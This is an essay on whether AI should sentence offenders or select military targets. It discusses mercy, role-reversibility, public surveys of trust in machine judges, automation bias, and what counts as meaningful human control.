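Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy those who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. A judge who feels nothing for a defendant can still meet this condition, which they call role-reversibility, because she too could go to prison. Role-reversibility gives judging an element of "there but for the grace of God", and it makes the court's decision something that citizens impose on themselves, because any of them might have been on either side of it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson see the jury as the clearest example. They think the principle would hold even if it made decisions no more accurate, and they suggest that courts will be ready for robot judges when there are robot defendants.

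The law professor Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where academics recommend new legal scholarship, argues that people who face prison should be able to plead with someone who can grasp its boredom and violence "on a visceral level". A robot could look downcast as it passed sentence, but it would only be simulating sadness.

Role-reversibility is hard to apply to real judges. A judge who went from a good school to a good law firm to the bench will almost certainly never break into a house because she owes money to a drug dealer. She is liable for burglary only in the sense that the law would apply to her if she did. Some judges could not change places with the defendant even in that sense. Under English law only a mother can commit infanticide, so a male judge could never be convicted of it, and no adult judge will ever stand trial as a child. If role-reversibility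 requires a realistic chance of changing places, most judges fail it, and it implies that we should recruit judges from the neighbourhoods where the police make the most arrests. If it requires only that the same laws apply to everyone, judges generally pass, but it is not obvious how this helps a burglar whose life the judge cannot imagine.

If Parliament gave one judge lifelong immunity from prosecution and she went on sentencing burglars exactly as before, they would have a new ground for complaint, because she would be punishing them under laws that she was free to break. So a judge's liability to prosecution matters, even if she will never be arrested. But her immunity is offensive because it puts one citizen above the others. A sentencing program does not do this, because it is not a citizen, and the minister who bought it, the engineers who built it and the voters who tolerated it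 could all be sentenced by it if they broke into a house.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a more general reply along these lines. He argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that a country with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way, so role-reversibility could be necessary only while humans judge. His argument seems right about self-government, since people who must live under a program have the same reason to keep it humane as people who must live under a statute. It is less convincing about sentencing, when a judge looks at the defendant and thinks that he could have been her son.

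Henderson and Brennan-Marquez now rely more on that moment in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They trace role-reversibility through ancient philosophers such as Aristotle and Seneca, and argue that it matters because it makes mercy easier. They say that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody could automate it, even in principle.

### The lighter of two just sentences

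Some of what people call mercy is only the correction of an injustice. According to the essay *Mercy*, President Obama cut a drug offender's sentence in 2015 to the 16 years she had already served, saying, "The punishment didn't fit the crime." A program that sentenced justly would never have given her the longer sentence, so she would not have needed a president to shorten it. In a February 2026 lecture, Brennan-Marquez said that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved, according to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

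Tasioulas places mercy within the range of sentences that the reasons support equally well. If three years and four are both just, a judge who chooses three is giving the offender something, as one person to another, rather than correcting an error. She may hope that he has repented, and her choice expresses her own values and character, whereas a program has no character to express. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, adds that much of what statisticians count as noise may be acceptable variation of this sort. He also lists mercy among the values to which nobody has a right.

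Suppose the law allows three to five years for a certain kind of burglary. Ames and Bell broke into similar houses, have similar records, and say they are sorry. The judge gives Bell four years, her usual sentence. Something in the way Ames talks about the family he robbed moves her, and she gives him three.

Bell can complain that the court treated him worse than Ames, who was no better, even though he cannot say that his own sentence is unjust or that he had a right to a year off. If the judge replies that Ames seemed more remorseful, Bell can ask why the guidelines should not give every remorseful defendant a year off. If she replies that nothing distinguished the two men, she has given Ames a year of freedom on a whim.

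Tasioulas can answer that some reasons permit a choice without requiring it. A woman with a spare concert ticket may give it to one friend because she likes his enthusiasm, without wronging her other friends. The obvious objection is that the ticket is hers, while the judge punishes on behalf of the public. Legal philosophers have long attacked mercy on similar grounds. Tasioulas notes that Kant thought mercy to offenders was the highest injustice, except in a few cases of offences against the sovereign himself. *Mercy in Context* quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who called mercy "a vice—a product of morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel, who thought it unfair to both victim and offender. Mercy's defenders include Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff.

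Mercy as Tasioulas understands it avoids part of this objection. If three years is a just punishment for what Ames did, neither the family nor the public has a claim to a fourth, so the judge has given away nothing that belonged to them. Bell's complaint about equality remains, and it gets stronger when we look at who receives leniency. The United States Sentencing Commission reported in 2017 that federal judges were 21 per cent less likely to go below the guidelines on their own initiative for black men than for similar white men. The commission could not control for everything the judges saw. But if Ames is white and Bell is black, Bell has good reason to doubt that the judge was responding to Ames's character.

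A program could avoid this by giving everyone three years. Bell would be better off and Ames no worse, so it is hard to object on behalf of either. Legislators could also write leniency into the rules, as England does by taking up to a third off sentences for early guilty pleas. An offender who meets the conditions can then insist on the discount, so by Brennan-Marquez's definition it isn't mercy. Yet people call an amnesty merciful even though it frees thousands of prisoners by a general rule. The people who declare the amnesty are being merciful, even if a computer prints the release papers, so on this view a program can carry out mercy but can't be its source.

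Others want machines to be capable of mercy. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, warned that people may come to feel subject to an "infernal machine" that ignores extenuating circumstances. He discussed the theorist Malcolm Bull, who proposes programming a capacity for mercy into machines because he thinks mercy makes power tolerable to those who live under it. Sales doubted that anyone could do so yet, but thought that machines might one day recognise hard cases and pass them to a human. Today's language models could probably do this already. But then only offenders whose cases look unusual could receive mercy, which would exclude Ames, whose case is ordinary.

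If a program gave everyone four years, Ames would still lose the chance to be considered for mercy. The United States Supreme Court recognised a loss of this kind in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), when it struck down automatic death sentences because they left no room for compassion towards the individual. The prisoners had a right to a court that could consider mercy, though no right to receive it. In 1991 the court declined to extend this right to a mandatory life sentence for possessing cocaine. If there is a right to be considered for mercy, Ames and Bell would both lose something they were owed, which answers the objection that nobody can complain of not receiving a gift.

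The public might also lose a way to see people more accurately. Van Grunsven (2026) argues in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* that automated courts would make it harder for the law to improve how we see people. The paper draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that much of morality lies in seeing people accurately. If several judges find that they cannot bring themselves to give the usual sentence to, say, women who killed violent husbands, that may be the first sign that the usual sentence is wrong. A program could follow a reform, but someone else would have to notice that it was needed.

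How to weigh all this against Bell's complaint is a matter of judgement, and Tasioulas accepts that neither consistency nor discretion need win overall. A court could reduce the conflict by letting a program set a maximum sentence of four years for anyone like Ames or Bell, which the judge could lower but not raise. A harsh judge could then not give Bell more than four years, though a more likeable man might still go free before him.

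### The soldier who does not shoot

The law of war allows a soldier to kill an enemy who is washing or lighting a cigarette, but soldiers have sometimes declined to. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several cases from memoirs. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not fire at a man who was running along a parapet holding up his trousers, because he no longer looked like a fascist. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, had a young Austrian in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu lowered his rifle and offered the shot to his corporal, who also refused it. Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath and did not want to shoot a naked man, so he gave the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German.

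Leveringhaus (2022) argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that a human ordered to kill can always decide not to, whereas an autonomous weapon that has selected a person will attack, so sending it removes the last chance for anyone to change their mind. He accepts that enemy soldiers have no right to be spared. But he thinks it is often better not to kill someone even when killing him is permissible, and that pity, empathy and mercy can move a soldier to see this.

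A weapon that obeyed the law as well as a good soldier would still have killed Orwell's man and Lussu's Austrian, because both were lawful targets. A human attacker might have let the enemy soldier live, so under the argument from mercy, unlike the objections from dignity, he can complain about more than the manner of his death.

Nobody knows how often soldiers refuse to kill an enemy they could shoot. The American historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed after the Second World War that no more than a quarter of riflemen in combat fired their weapons, which would suggest that refusal was common, but later historians found little sign that he had gathered the evidence. Memoirs favour memorable cases, and refusal did not always save the target. The German whom Robert Graves declined to shoot was killed anyway. Leveringhaus accepts that modern weapons had already weakened the power to refuse, though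 even the pilot of a high-altitude bomber still has to decide whether to press the button. A drone pilot may be thousands of miles away and still see on his screen that a man is holding up his trousers, the detail that kept George Orwell from shooting.

Soldiers who can disobey orders out of pity can also kill out of rage. In March 1968, a company of American soldiers that had lost men to mines and booby traps murdered several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. In 2005, American marines killed 24 civilians in the Iraqi town of Haditha after a roadside bomb killed one of the marines. Leveringhaus mentions Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering 17 civilians. Arkin's point that robots feel no anger applies most strongly to killings like these.

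At My Lai the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers, and his crew helped fly them out. His courage is an example of what Leveringhaus wants to preserve, but the villagers needed it only because other soldiers had chosen to kill them. If we had to accept one My Lai for every few hundred enemies spared like Lussu's Austrian, that would be a bad trade, since the villagers had a right to live that the Austrian had lost. Leveringhaus says that because sparing an enemy is not a duty, saving enough lives could justify replacing soldiers with machines, and his argument only raises the standard the machines must meet.

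People can also refuse before a weapon is launched. According to a passage reproduced by The Open University, Field Marshal Rommel burned Hitler's 1942 order to kill enemy soldiers found behind German lines. A general's refusal like this can protect more men than a rifleman's can. A commander could likewise decline to send autonomous weapons, but he would have to decide without seeing the person who might be killed, and it was seeing the man with the cigarette that moved Lussu.

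Engineers could also build weapons that refuse some orders. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, expects complex weapons to do this, for example when told to destroy a target with many civilians nearby. He worries that a commander whom the machine stops from breaking the law has not chosen to obey it. This is a fair point about the commander, but the civilians would surely prefer the refusal. The harder problem for Leveringhaus's critics is that such a weapon would refuse only unlawful attacks, and Orwell's man was a lawful target. An army could program its weapons to leave men alone while they bathe or smoke, and that rule would have saved Graves's German, whom Graves's own scruple did not save. But the army would lose easy kills, and its soldiers might ask why their weapons were sparing men who would be shooting at them an hour later.

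## Whether the preference for a human decider is nostalgia

Tasioulas's sceptic suspects that the wish for a human judge is only nostalgia. Set out as an argument, the charge goes like this:

1. Many people would rather have a human decide about their life or liberty.
2. They would feel this way even if human decisions had no special value, because people like what they are used to, distrust change and defend their own jobs.
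3. If people would have a feeling whether or not it was right, the feeling is no evidence that it is right.
4. So the preference gives us no reason to think that anything is lost when a machine decides.

The charge of nostalgia is what philosophers call a debunking argument, which challenges a belief by pointing to its causes. Suppose a man who has drunk in the same pub for forty years says it has the best beer in the county. He may be right, but he would say so anyway, so a stranger shouldn't rely on his word, though she could still taste the beer herself. A debunking argument likewise removes one piece of evidence and leaves the question open. It doesn't affect the point that a burglar can ask a judge to defend the sentence, because we can assess that without asking how anyone feels about machines. It does threaten Tasioulas's appeals to what people value, such as his claim that litigants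 want their day in court even if they expect to lose.

The argument works only if the cause it names produces the preference. Professional self-interest may produce it in judges. Tasioulas reports Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein as saying that officials who lose their discretion may feel diminished or even humiliated. We should therefore discount a judge's objections to machine judges, as we would a taxi driver's objections to driverless taxis. But professional self-interest cannot explain why defendants, or people who have never been inside a court, would want a human judge.

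The sceptic can better explain the preference as habit. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview by a programme that supports his research, Tasioulas observes that people support trial by jury even if experts would reach better verdicts. Yet the Netherlands tries criminals without juries or lay judges, and the Dutch don't seem to feel deprived. Americans' attachment to juries probably owes a lot to growing up with them, and their attachment to human judges may too.

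To test whether the preference is just habit, we could imagine a country where a program had always passed sentence, and had done it as justly as judges do elsewhere. Would anybody there campaign for human judges? The nearest real case is the United States, where from 1987 to 2005 federal judges had to follow guidelines that set a narrow range for each sentence, mostly from the offence and the offender's record. Judges and lawyers were still protesting long after the rules had become routine, which habit alone would not predict. But much of their anger was about how long the sentences were, and that objection would not apply to a program assumed to sentence as justly as judges do.

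### What people say when researchers ask them

The most detailed evidence comes from Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In September 2020 they gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three stories in which a decision goes against a man called John Smith. He is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, kept in jail until his trial on a marijuana charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller has a fatal heart attack while he is robbing her. The stories varied in whether the decider was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether other people could follow how the decision was reached. A hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

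On average, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30, and each raised the algorithm's ratings about as much as the human's. An algorithm that offered both therefore scored about as well as a human who offered neither.

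Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough they thought the decider was, whether it had understood John's point of view, and whether he would feel he had had a chance to speak. In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, thoroughness for 27, understanding for 12 and the chance to speak for 2. These shares are rough because they depend on a statistical assumption that nobody can check. Participants had read that the algorithm could predict John's behaviour very accurately, in the same words used for the human judge, but many evidently didn't believe it. More than half of the gap therefore seems to come from doubts about performance, which we set aside when we assume equal performance. The four beliefs together leave a little under a third of the gap unexplained, and that remainder could be a response to a real value or could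 be habit.

Chen and colleagues predict that the gap will shrink, and might even reverse, where machines can be shown to be more accurate. Their participants answered before ChatGPT existed, so opinions may have changed. But *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 7,651 people, found that people still rated machine judges as less fair. In some versions a human judge reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. This closed the gap, except among Black liberals, for whom it closed only part of it. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice of a seminar about the research, the experimenters also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. A brief review worked too, though it should have satisfied participants less if they had cared about somebody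 weighing the case. This is the sceptic's best evidence, because it suggests that people respond to a human's presence more than to anything the human does.

UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Those told how the AI worked, or how it had reached its recommendation, trusted the process more than those given no explanation (4.22 against 2.82 on a seven-point scale) and were less inclined to appeal. The researchers think this is mainly because an explanation made people feel that the court respected them. But the ruling was the same in every version, so an explanation could just as easily have discouraged people from appealing against a wrong ruling.

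In The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict*, 43 per cent of respondents said they would rather have an AI judge than a human one. Among those the justice system had mistreated, particularly black and Hispanic people, a majority would choose the AI. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) found that black Americans were more inclined to prefer automated traffic enforcement to the police when the police force had few black officers. For these people, a machine may be a way to escape a particular kind of human. This is in tension with the finding about black liberals, but a person can distrust both the judges and the software the courts would buy.

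People's apparent preference for a human decider also depends on whether researchers ask them to choose a decider or to rate decisions. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about redistributing money, more than 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a person to make the decision. Yet participants gave higher ratings to decisions made by people. Their ratings depended mostly on what they stood to gain and on their own ideas of fairness.

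The psychologist Mandeep Dhami has reported that offenders want a human to sentence them even if the human makes more errors. This is awkward for the sceptic, because offenders have more at stake than the public and would suffer from the errors themselves. But an offender may be hoping for an error in his favour. If he thinks he can charm a judge, or that the judge may be in a good mood, he wants the inconsistency that a machine would remove. To find out whether he values a human judge for any other reason, researchers would have to tell him that all the additional errors would make sentences longer.

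The public is more hostile to autonomous weapons. In a 2020 Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61 per cent of adults in 28 countries opposed using them and 21 per cent were in favour. Two thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill. However, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to use such weapons if these would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so. An objection that weakens when it would put one's own side at a disadvantage is hardly absolute. It is also poor evidence of what we owe to enemy soldiers, since those respondents were weighing the lives of their own.

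If the preference were only habit, we might expect it to fade as people got used to machines. But Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and get some wrong, became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human. No country has let machines sentence offenders by themselves for long enough to show what years of familiarity would do.

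### An obstacle or a sign of something valuable

In the "Dignity" chapter of *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that people want a face-to-face hearing before someone who can make exceptions, but they treat this mainly as psychological resistance that reformers have to deal with. This is partly why they mostly recommend using algorithms to aid officials rather than replace them. They also think noise can be bad enough to violate people's rights. In the American asylum system, which allocated cases at random, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, so a human hearing would have been little comfort to an applicant who drew the first judge.

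Tasioulas replies that a judge who departs from a rule adds noise only if she has no good reason to, or if judges are bad at recognising when there is one. He also thinks human decisions have a value even when judges simply follow the rules, because the judge can still answer for the result. He reads people's discomfort with machine judges as a sign that they have noticed this value, even if they cannot say what it is.

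But Tasioulas cannot argue that a human judge is valuable because people prefer one. In an essay criticising AI researchers who equate the good with satisfying preferences, he says that preferences can come from prejudice, false information or adapting to oppression. So after telling AI2050 that many people would "viscerally reject" a sentence from a machine, he asks whether they are justified. Surveys cannot answer that question for either side. Kahneman and his co-authors are entitled to treat the preference as an obstacle only after they have looked for good reasons behind it and found none, or found that other reasons outweigh them.

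### Four tests for the complaint

If preferring a human decider isn't evidence that the preference is justified, we have to examine the complaint against machine decisions directly. A good complaint should still apply when the machine decides as well as a person. It should also show who loses what and why machines may diagnose cancer but not pass sentence, without ruling out automation that we rightly accept.

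Many common complaints about machine deciders fail if we assume that machines decide as well as people. In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, the Canadian writer Stephen Downes (2026) discusses an article in which Zoe McCallum argues that AI knows the whole of the law and isn't swayed by the time of day. Downes asks why it still doesn't feel right to be judged by a machine, and whether this is just human bias disregarding the facts. He answers that people can sense countless differences between cases without being able to name them, and that AI systems are toys compared with a brain of 86 billion neurons. If he is right, human judges will decide better than machines, which is a good reason to keep them. But that reason would give the burglar no grounds for complaint once a machine decided just as well.

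Other complaints pass that test but do not identify what anybody has lost. The complaint that these machines violate human dignity is one of them, until someone explains what a soldier killed by a drone lacks that a soldier killed by a shell had. The complaint about answerability is better because it identifies a loss, since the burglar no longer has a person who must defend the sentence. The complaint about mercy does too, because Ames and Bell lose the chance that a judge will choose the lighter of two just sentences. Judges would lose part of their job, and some would mind very much, but courts do not exist for the benefit of judges.

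Cancer diagnosis, where Tasioulas gives the human element almost no weight, is a harder test. The best explanation of why it differs from sentencing is that a tumour is malignant or not, whoever examines it, and a diagnosis accuses the patient of nothing. A sentence blames a man and locks him up, so somebody owes him a justification. Empathy cannot explain the difference, because a cancer patient needs it at least as much as a burglar does. The complaint also doesn't apply to every part of sentencing. A forecast of whether the burglar will reoffend is much more like a diagnosis than a punishment, so the complaint gives no reason to stop a machine from making it.

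Public opinion follows this distinction only loosely. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) found that people also resist medical AI, even when it is as accurate as a doctor, partly because they think it will overlook what is unusual about them. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the gap was 0.35 points for the camera refund and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, a difference that chance could easily produce. If people were uneasy only about machines that blame and punish, the refund dispute, which was over a smudged lens, should have produced little or no gap.

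The last test of this preference is the automation we already accept. Several countries use a points formula to rank patients waiting for a donated kidney. The ranking may decide whether a patient lives, yet few people would want an official to compare her life with another patient's instead. So the complaint against machine deciders can't be that every grave decision needs a human, or that every penalty does, since we also accept speed cameras.

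A narrower complaint passes all four tests. It is that a person should answer for the decision when the state condemns someone and punishes him severely for what he in particular did. This complaint has no good equivalent in war, because an army does not condemn the enemy soldiers it attacks. A soldier who objects that nobody considered him individually must also object to artillery. He can still complain of losing the chance that someone would spare him, but only if a human attacker could have seen him.

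### What a human judge is worth

Even a complaint that passes every test may be worth little. Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants to sentence. Its judges would sentence 50 of them unjustly, and a machine would sentence 30 unjustly. Suppose also that every unjust sentence is a year too long, and that the judges really listen to each defendant and answer for each sentence.

It is unsettled whether any machine is that much better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that comparisons of judges and algorithms have had mixed results, although language models were more consistent than 123 retired judges in the two fictional cases used in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026). If the figures were right, keeping the judges would give 1,000 people an answerable judge, but 20 of them would each spend a year in prison that they did not deserve.

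The two groups of victims need not overlap much. If ten defendants would get an unjust sentence either way, the judges would wrong 40 people whom the machine would have treated justly, and the machine would wrong 20 whom the judges would have. Those 20 could fairly say that a human would have got their case right. But if the court keeps the judges, the 40 can say the same about the machine, and their claim is at least as strong.

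Twenty extra years spread over 1,000 defendants comes to about a week each. If they did not yet know which group they would be in, some people would serve that extra week to have a person hear them and take responsibility for their sentence, and I don't think they would be foolish. The table gives the same calculation for a smaller and a larger difference.

| Unjust sentences by judges | Unjust sentences by the machine | Extra people wronged by keeping judges | Extra risk for each defendant | Average extra time in prison |
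|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 2 | 1 in 500 | about 18 hours |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 1 in 50 | about a week |
| 230 | 30 | 200 | 1 in 5 | about ten weeks |

The average of about one extra week per person makes the harm look milder than it is, because 980 of every 1,000 people serve no extra time and the other 20 serve an extra year. A defendant may take that gamble with his own liberty, but it is different for somebody else to take it for him. Judges should not make the decision, because they would keep their jobs and serve none of the time. Voters have a better claim, since they have to live under the courts and some of what they would be preserving belongs to them, such as the public condemnation that Taylor values. But most voters will never be defendants, so they would be preserving something for themselves while other people served most of the extra time.

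A defender of judges can reply that voters already accept unjust sentences for worse reasons, such as saving money, when their governments pay defence lawyers too little to prepare their cases. That is true, but it is a better argument for paying the lawyers enough.

If the difference were two, the state could reasonably keep its judges without asking anyone. It could not be sure that the difference was real. Even if judges and machine each wronged 3 per cent of defendants in the long run, chance alone would produce a gap of eight or more between two batches of 1,000 about a third of the time. The comparison also requires someone to identify the unjust sentences, which is the difficulty Ryberg raised. If the difference were 200, keeping the judges would be indefensible, because nearly a quarter of the people before them would be serving a year too long, and an explanation would be little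 consolation.

A difference of 20 matters, but it is small enough that reasonable people can disagree about it. There is less room for disagreement in war, because the bystanders who would die if an army left decisions to humans get nothing in return.

### Letting defendants choose

If a defendant is owed a human decision, he can presumably decline it. Tasioulas tells AI2050 that he believes in a right to have a person make the initial decision, not only a right to appeal to one. He finds a qualified version of this right in Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which already lets people consent to some fully automated decisions, though it does not cover criminal courts. American federal defendants can also give up a jury and be tried by a judge alone, if the court and the prosecution agree. A similar rule for sentencing would let the offenders in Dhami's report be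 sentenced by a human, while allowing defendants who distrust the courts to choose a machine.

The choice would mean little unless the defendant knew the error rates and could get either kind of sentence equally quickly. A man in jail who could see the program tomorrow or a judge in four months would probably choose the program, whatever he thought of judges. Governments would be tempted not to shorten the wait for a judge, since each person who chose the program instead would save them money.

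Defendants would also choose whichever decider was more lenient. Suppose a burglary and a fraud each deserve 30 months. The judges give burglars 36 months and fraudsters 24, and the machine does the reverse. Competent defence lawyers would advise burglars to choose the machine and fraudsters to choose the judges, and everybody would get 24 months. Each decider is right on average, but letting defendants choose makes every sentence six months too short. Victims could fairly object, and the court could prevent the short sentences only by making the judges and the machine agree more closely, or by not letting defendants choose.

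Defendants' choices would also affect one another. Tasioulas worries that people will lose their capacity for legal judgement as machines take over, because discussing hypothetical cases doesn't train a judge the way deciding real ones does. If nine in ten defendants chose the program, judges would get little practice, and their unjust sentences might rise from 50 in 1,000 to 70. For the one in ten who still wanted a judge, the extra risk of an unjust sentence would then be twice what it was before. To keep its judges competent, the state might have to send them some defendants who would prefer the machine.

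## Whether human approval keeps what is valued

Hardly any court or army lets people choose between a human and a machine. Most that use these programs have the machine recommend a decision and a person approve it, and they assume that this approval keeps the decision human. In Taylor's example, Judge Joe approves every sentence his program recommends, so a signature alone cannot be enough.

### When approving is deciding

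The teacher who let a substitute's mark stand could answer for it because he had reread the essay. A judge can answer for a program's four-year sentence in the same way, but only if she reads the burglar's file, forms her own view of what he deserves, and is ready to change the sentence if she disagrees. If he then asks why he got four years, she can give him reasons, even though the program proposed the sentence. Taylor's *Justice by Algorithm* defines control over a sentence as requiring "both the power and willingness" to decide. Joe has the power but not the willingness. An overworked judge may be willing but lack the time, with much the same result for the burglar.

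Counting how often a judge agrees with a sentencing program doesn't reveal whether she checks its recommendations. If the program is right 97 times in 100, a careful judge will also agree with it nearly always, and will differ from one who approves everything only in the other three cases. Airport scanners sometimes project the image of a gun into a picture of real luggage to test whether the screener is still looking. A court could similarly add an occasional false recommendation to a judge's list, as long as someone told her before she passed sentence. The false recommendation would have to be plausible, because even a judge who approves by habit might notice an obvious error, such as nine years for a first-time shoplifter.

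It also matters whether the judge or the program decides first. For *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice to find out what sentence the prosecutor wanted for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a three chose a little over five months on average, and those who rolled a nine chose nearly eight. A number from a program that is usually right would probably influence a judge more than a dice roll. A judge could protect herself by writing down her own sentence before looking at the program's, but then the program would save her no time.

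### How far people defer

Since 2002, courts across Virginia have had a simple risk score for people convicted of drug and property felonies. Lawmakers wanted to keep the least dangerous quarter of these offenders out of prison, so those with low scores were recommended for an alternative such as probation. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) compared sentences before and after the score was introduced, and compared offenders who scored just under the cutoff with those just over it. In response to the score, judges gave shorter sentences to low scorers and longer ones to high scorers. But reoffending did not detectably fall, and judges seemed to use the score less over time. Garrett, Jakubow and Monahan found in 2019 that only about four in ten of the offenders recommended for an alternative received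 one.

One reason was youth. Young people reoffend more, and on one version of the form a thief under 30 got 13 points for his age alone, when a total above 38 ruled out the recommendation. Judges have long been lenient with young people because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a man of 40, and they continued to be. Their leniency undid much of what the score could have achieved, but a defender of human judges would hope to see it, because the judges were considering blame, which the score did not cover.

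Other officials have behaved more like Joe. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to AlgorithmWatch, a German research group. Perhaps the program was very good, but busy clerks who had to justify each change would also rarely make one.

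In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. All had gauges, which were always accurate, and some also had a computer that flagged events and gave instructions. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without it. When its instructions contradicted the gauges, they followed them about 65 per cent of the time.

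In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated security task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course in AI might therefore lead officers to rely on it too much, while a longer one might correct this. However, the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes had no deadly consequences.

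Trained soldiers make the same kind of mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

How much people deferred to the machine varied across these studies. The Virginia judges had time and long experience weighing factors the score ignored, while the Patriot crew had neither and could not see the aircraft. A targeting officer is usually closer to the crew's position than the judges', particularly if he has about 20 seconds for each name, as officers who used Lavender reported.

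Deference can also begin before the judge decides anything. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) argues that risk scores displace what a court would otherwise learn about a defendant's intentions and motives. The defendant's reasons for staying out of trouble come to matter less than the features he shares with people who reoffended, and he can do little to rebut the comparison. Even if the judge departs from the score, the court may have spent the hearing discussing it.

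### What a real check costs

Courts might try to reduce deference to the machine by pressing judges to overrule it more often, but this can make sentences worse. Suppose a program passes 30 unjust sentences in 1,000. If a judge approves them all, 30 remain unjust. A conscientious judge might correct half of those but also make 2 per cent of the 970 just sentences unjust, which is about 19, leaving 34 unjust sentences in total. To reduce the number of unjust sentences, she would have to wrongly change fewer than one just sentence in 65. If the program passed only ten unjust sentences and she still corrected half, she would have to wrongly change fewer than one in 198.

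Better programs therefore leave less room for useful correction. A court could have to choose between an approval that adds no errors but preserves nothing of value, and one that keeps a judge answerable but leads to a few more unjust sentences. Courts have not reached that point with bail. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge did better than the score alone would have, so the check was worth having for its results.

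### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they hardly controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. One of her cases is the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who were used to the autopilot flying at that height, mishandled the aircraft. Much of the early blame fell on the pilots.

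A later case fits the description closely. In March 2018 a test car fitted with Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years' probation.

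Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also faulted Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is doing the work. The company had given her a job that humans do badly, and when she failed at it, the law held her responsible rather than the people who had designed the job.

A rule that requires approval can create such a job on purpose. If a court martial tried an analyst for approving a wrong name after 20 seconds, it would be trying him for a pace his superiors had set. Punishing him would formally close the responsibility gap, but it would be unfair in the same way that Sparrow thought punishing the commander would be.

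*What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, part of a training tool produced with Britain's defence science laboratory, offers a fairer model, which it takes from the ethicist Deane Baker. A dog's handler is responsible for a bite he did not order, because he was in charge of the dog. If a neighbour lent him the dog without mentioning that it hates postmen, she shares the responsibility. Under this model, Uber's managers would have shared responsibility with Vasquez in the Tempe case. An army could also hold an officer responsible without having him approve every attack, provided that he understood how the weapon behaved and had control of it.

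### Whose control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, also think that control does not consist in approving each action. They set two conditions:

1. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. They call this tracking.
2. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for it. They call this tracing.

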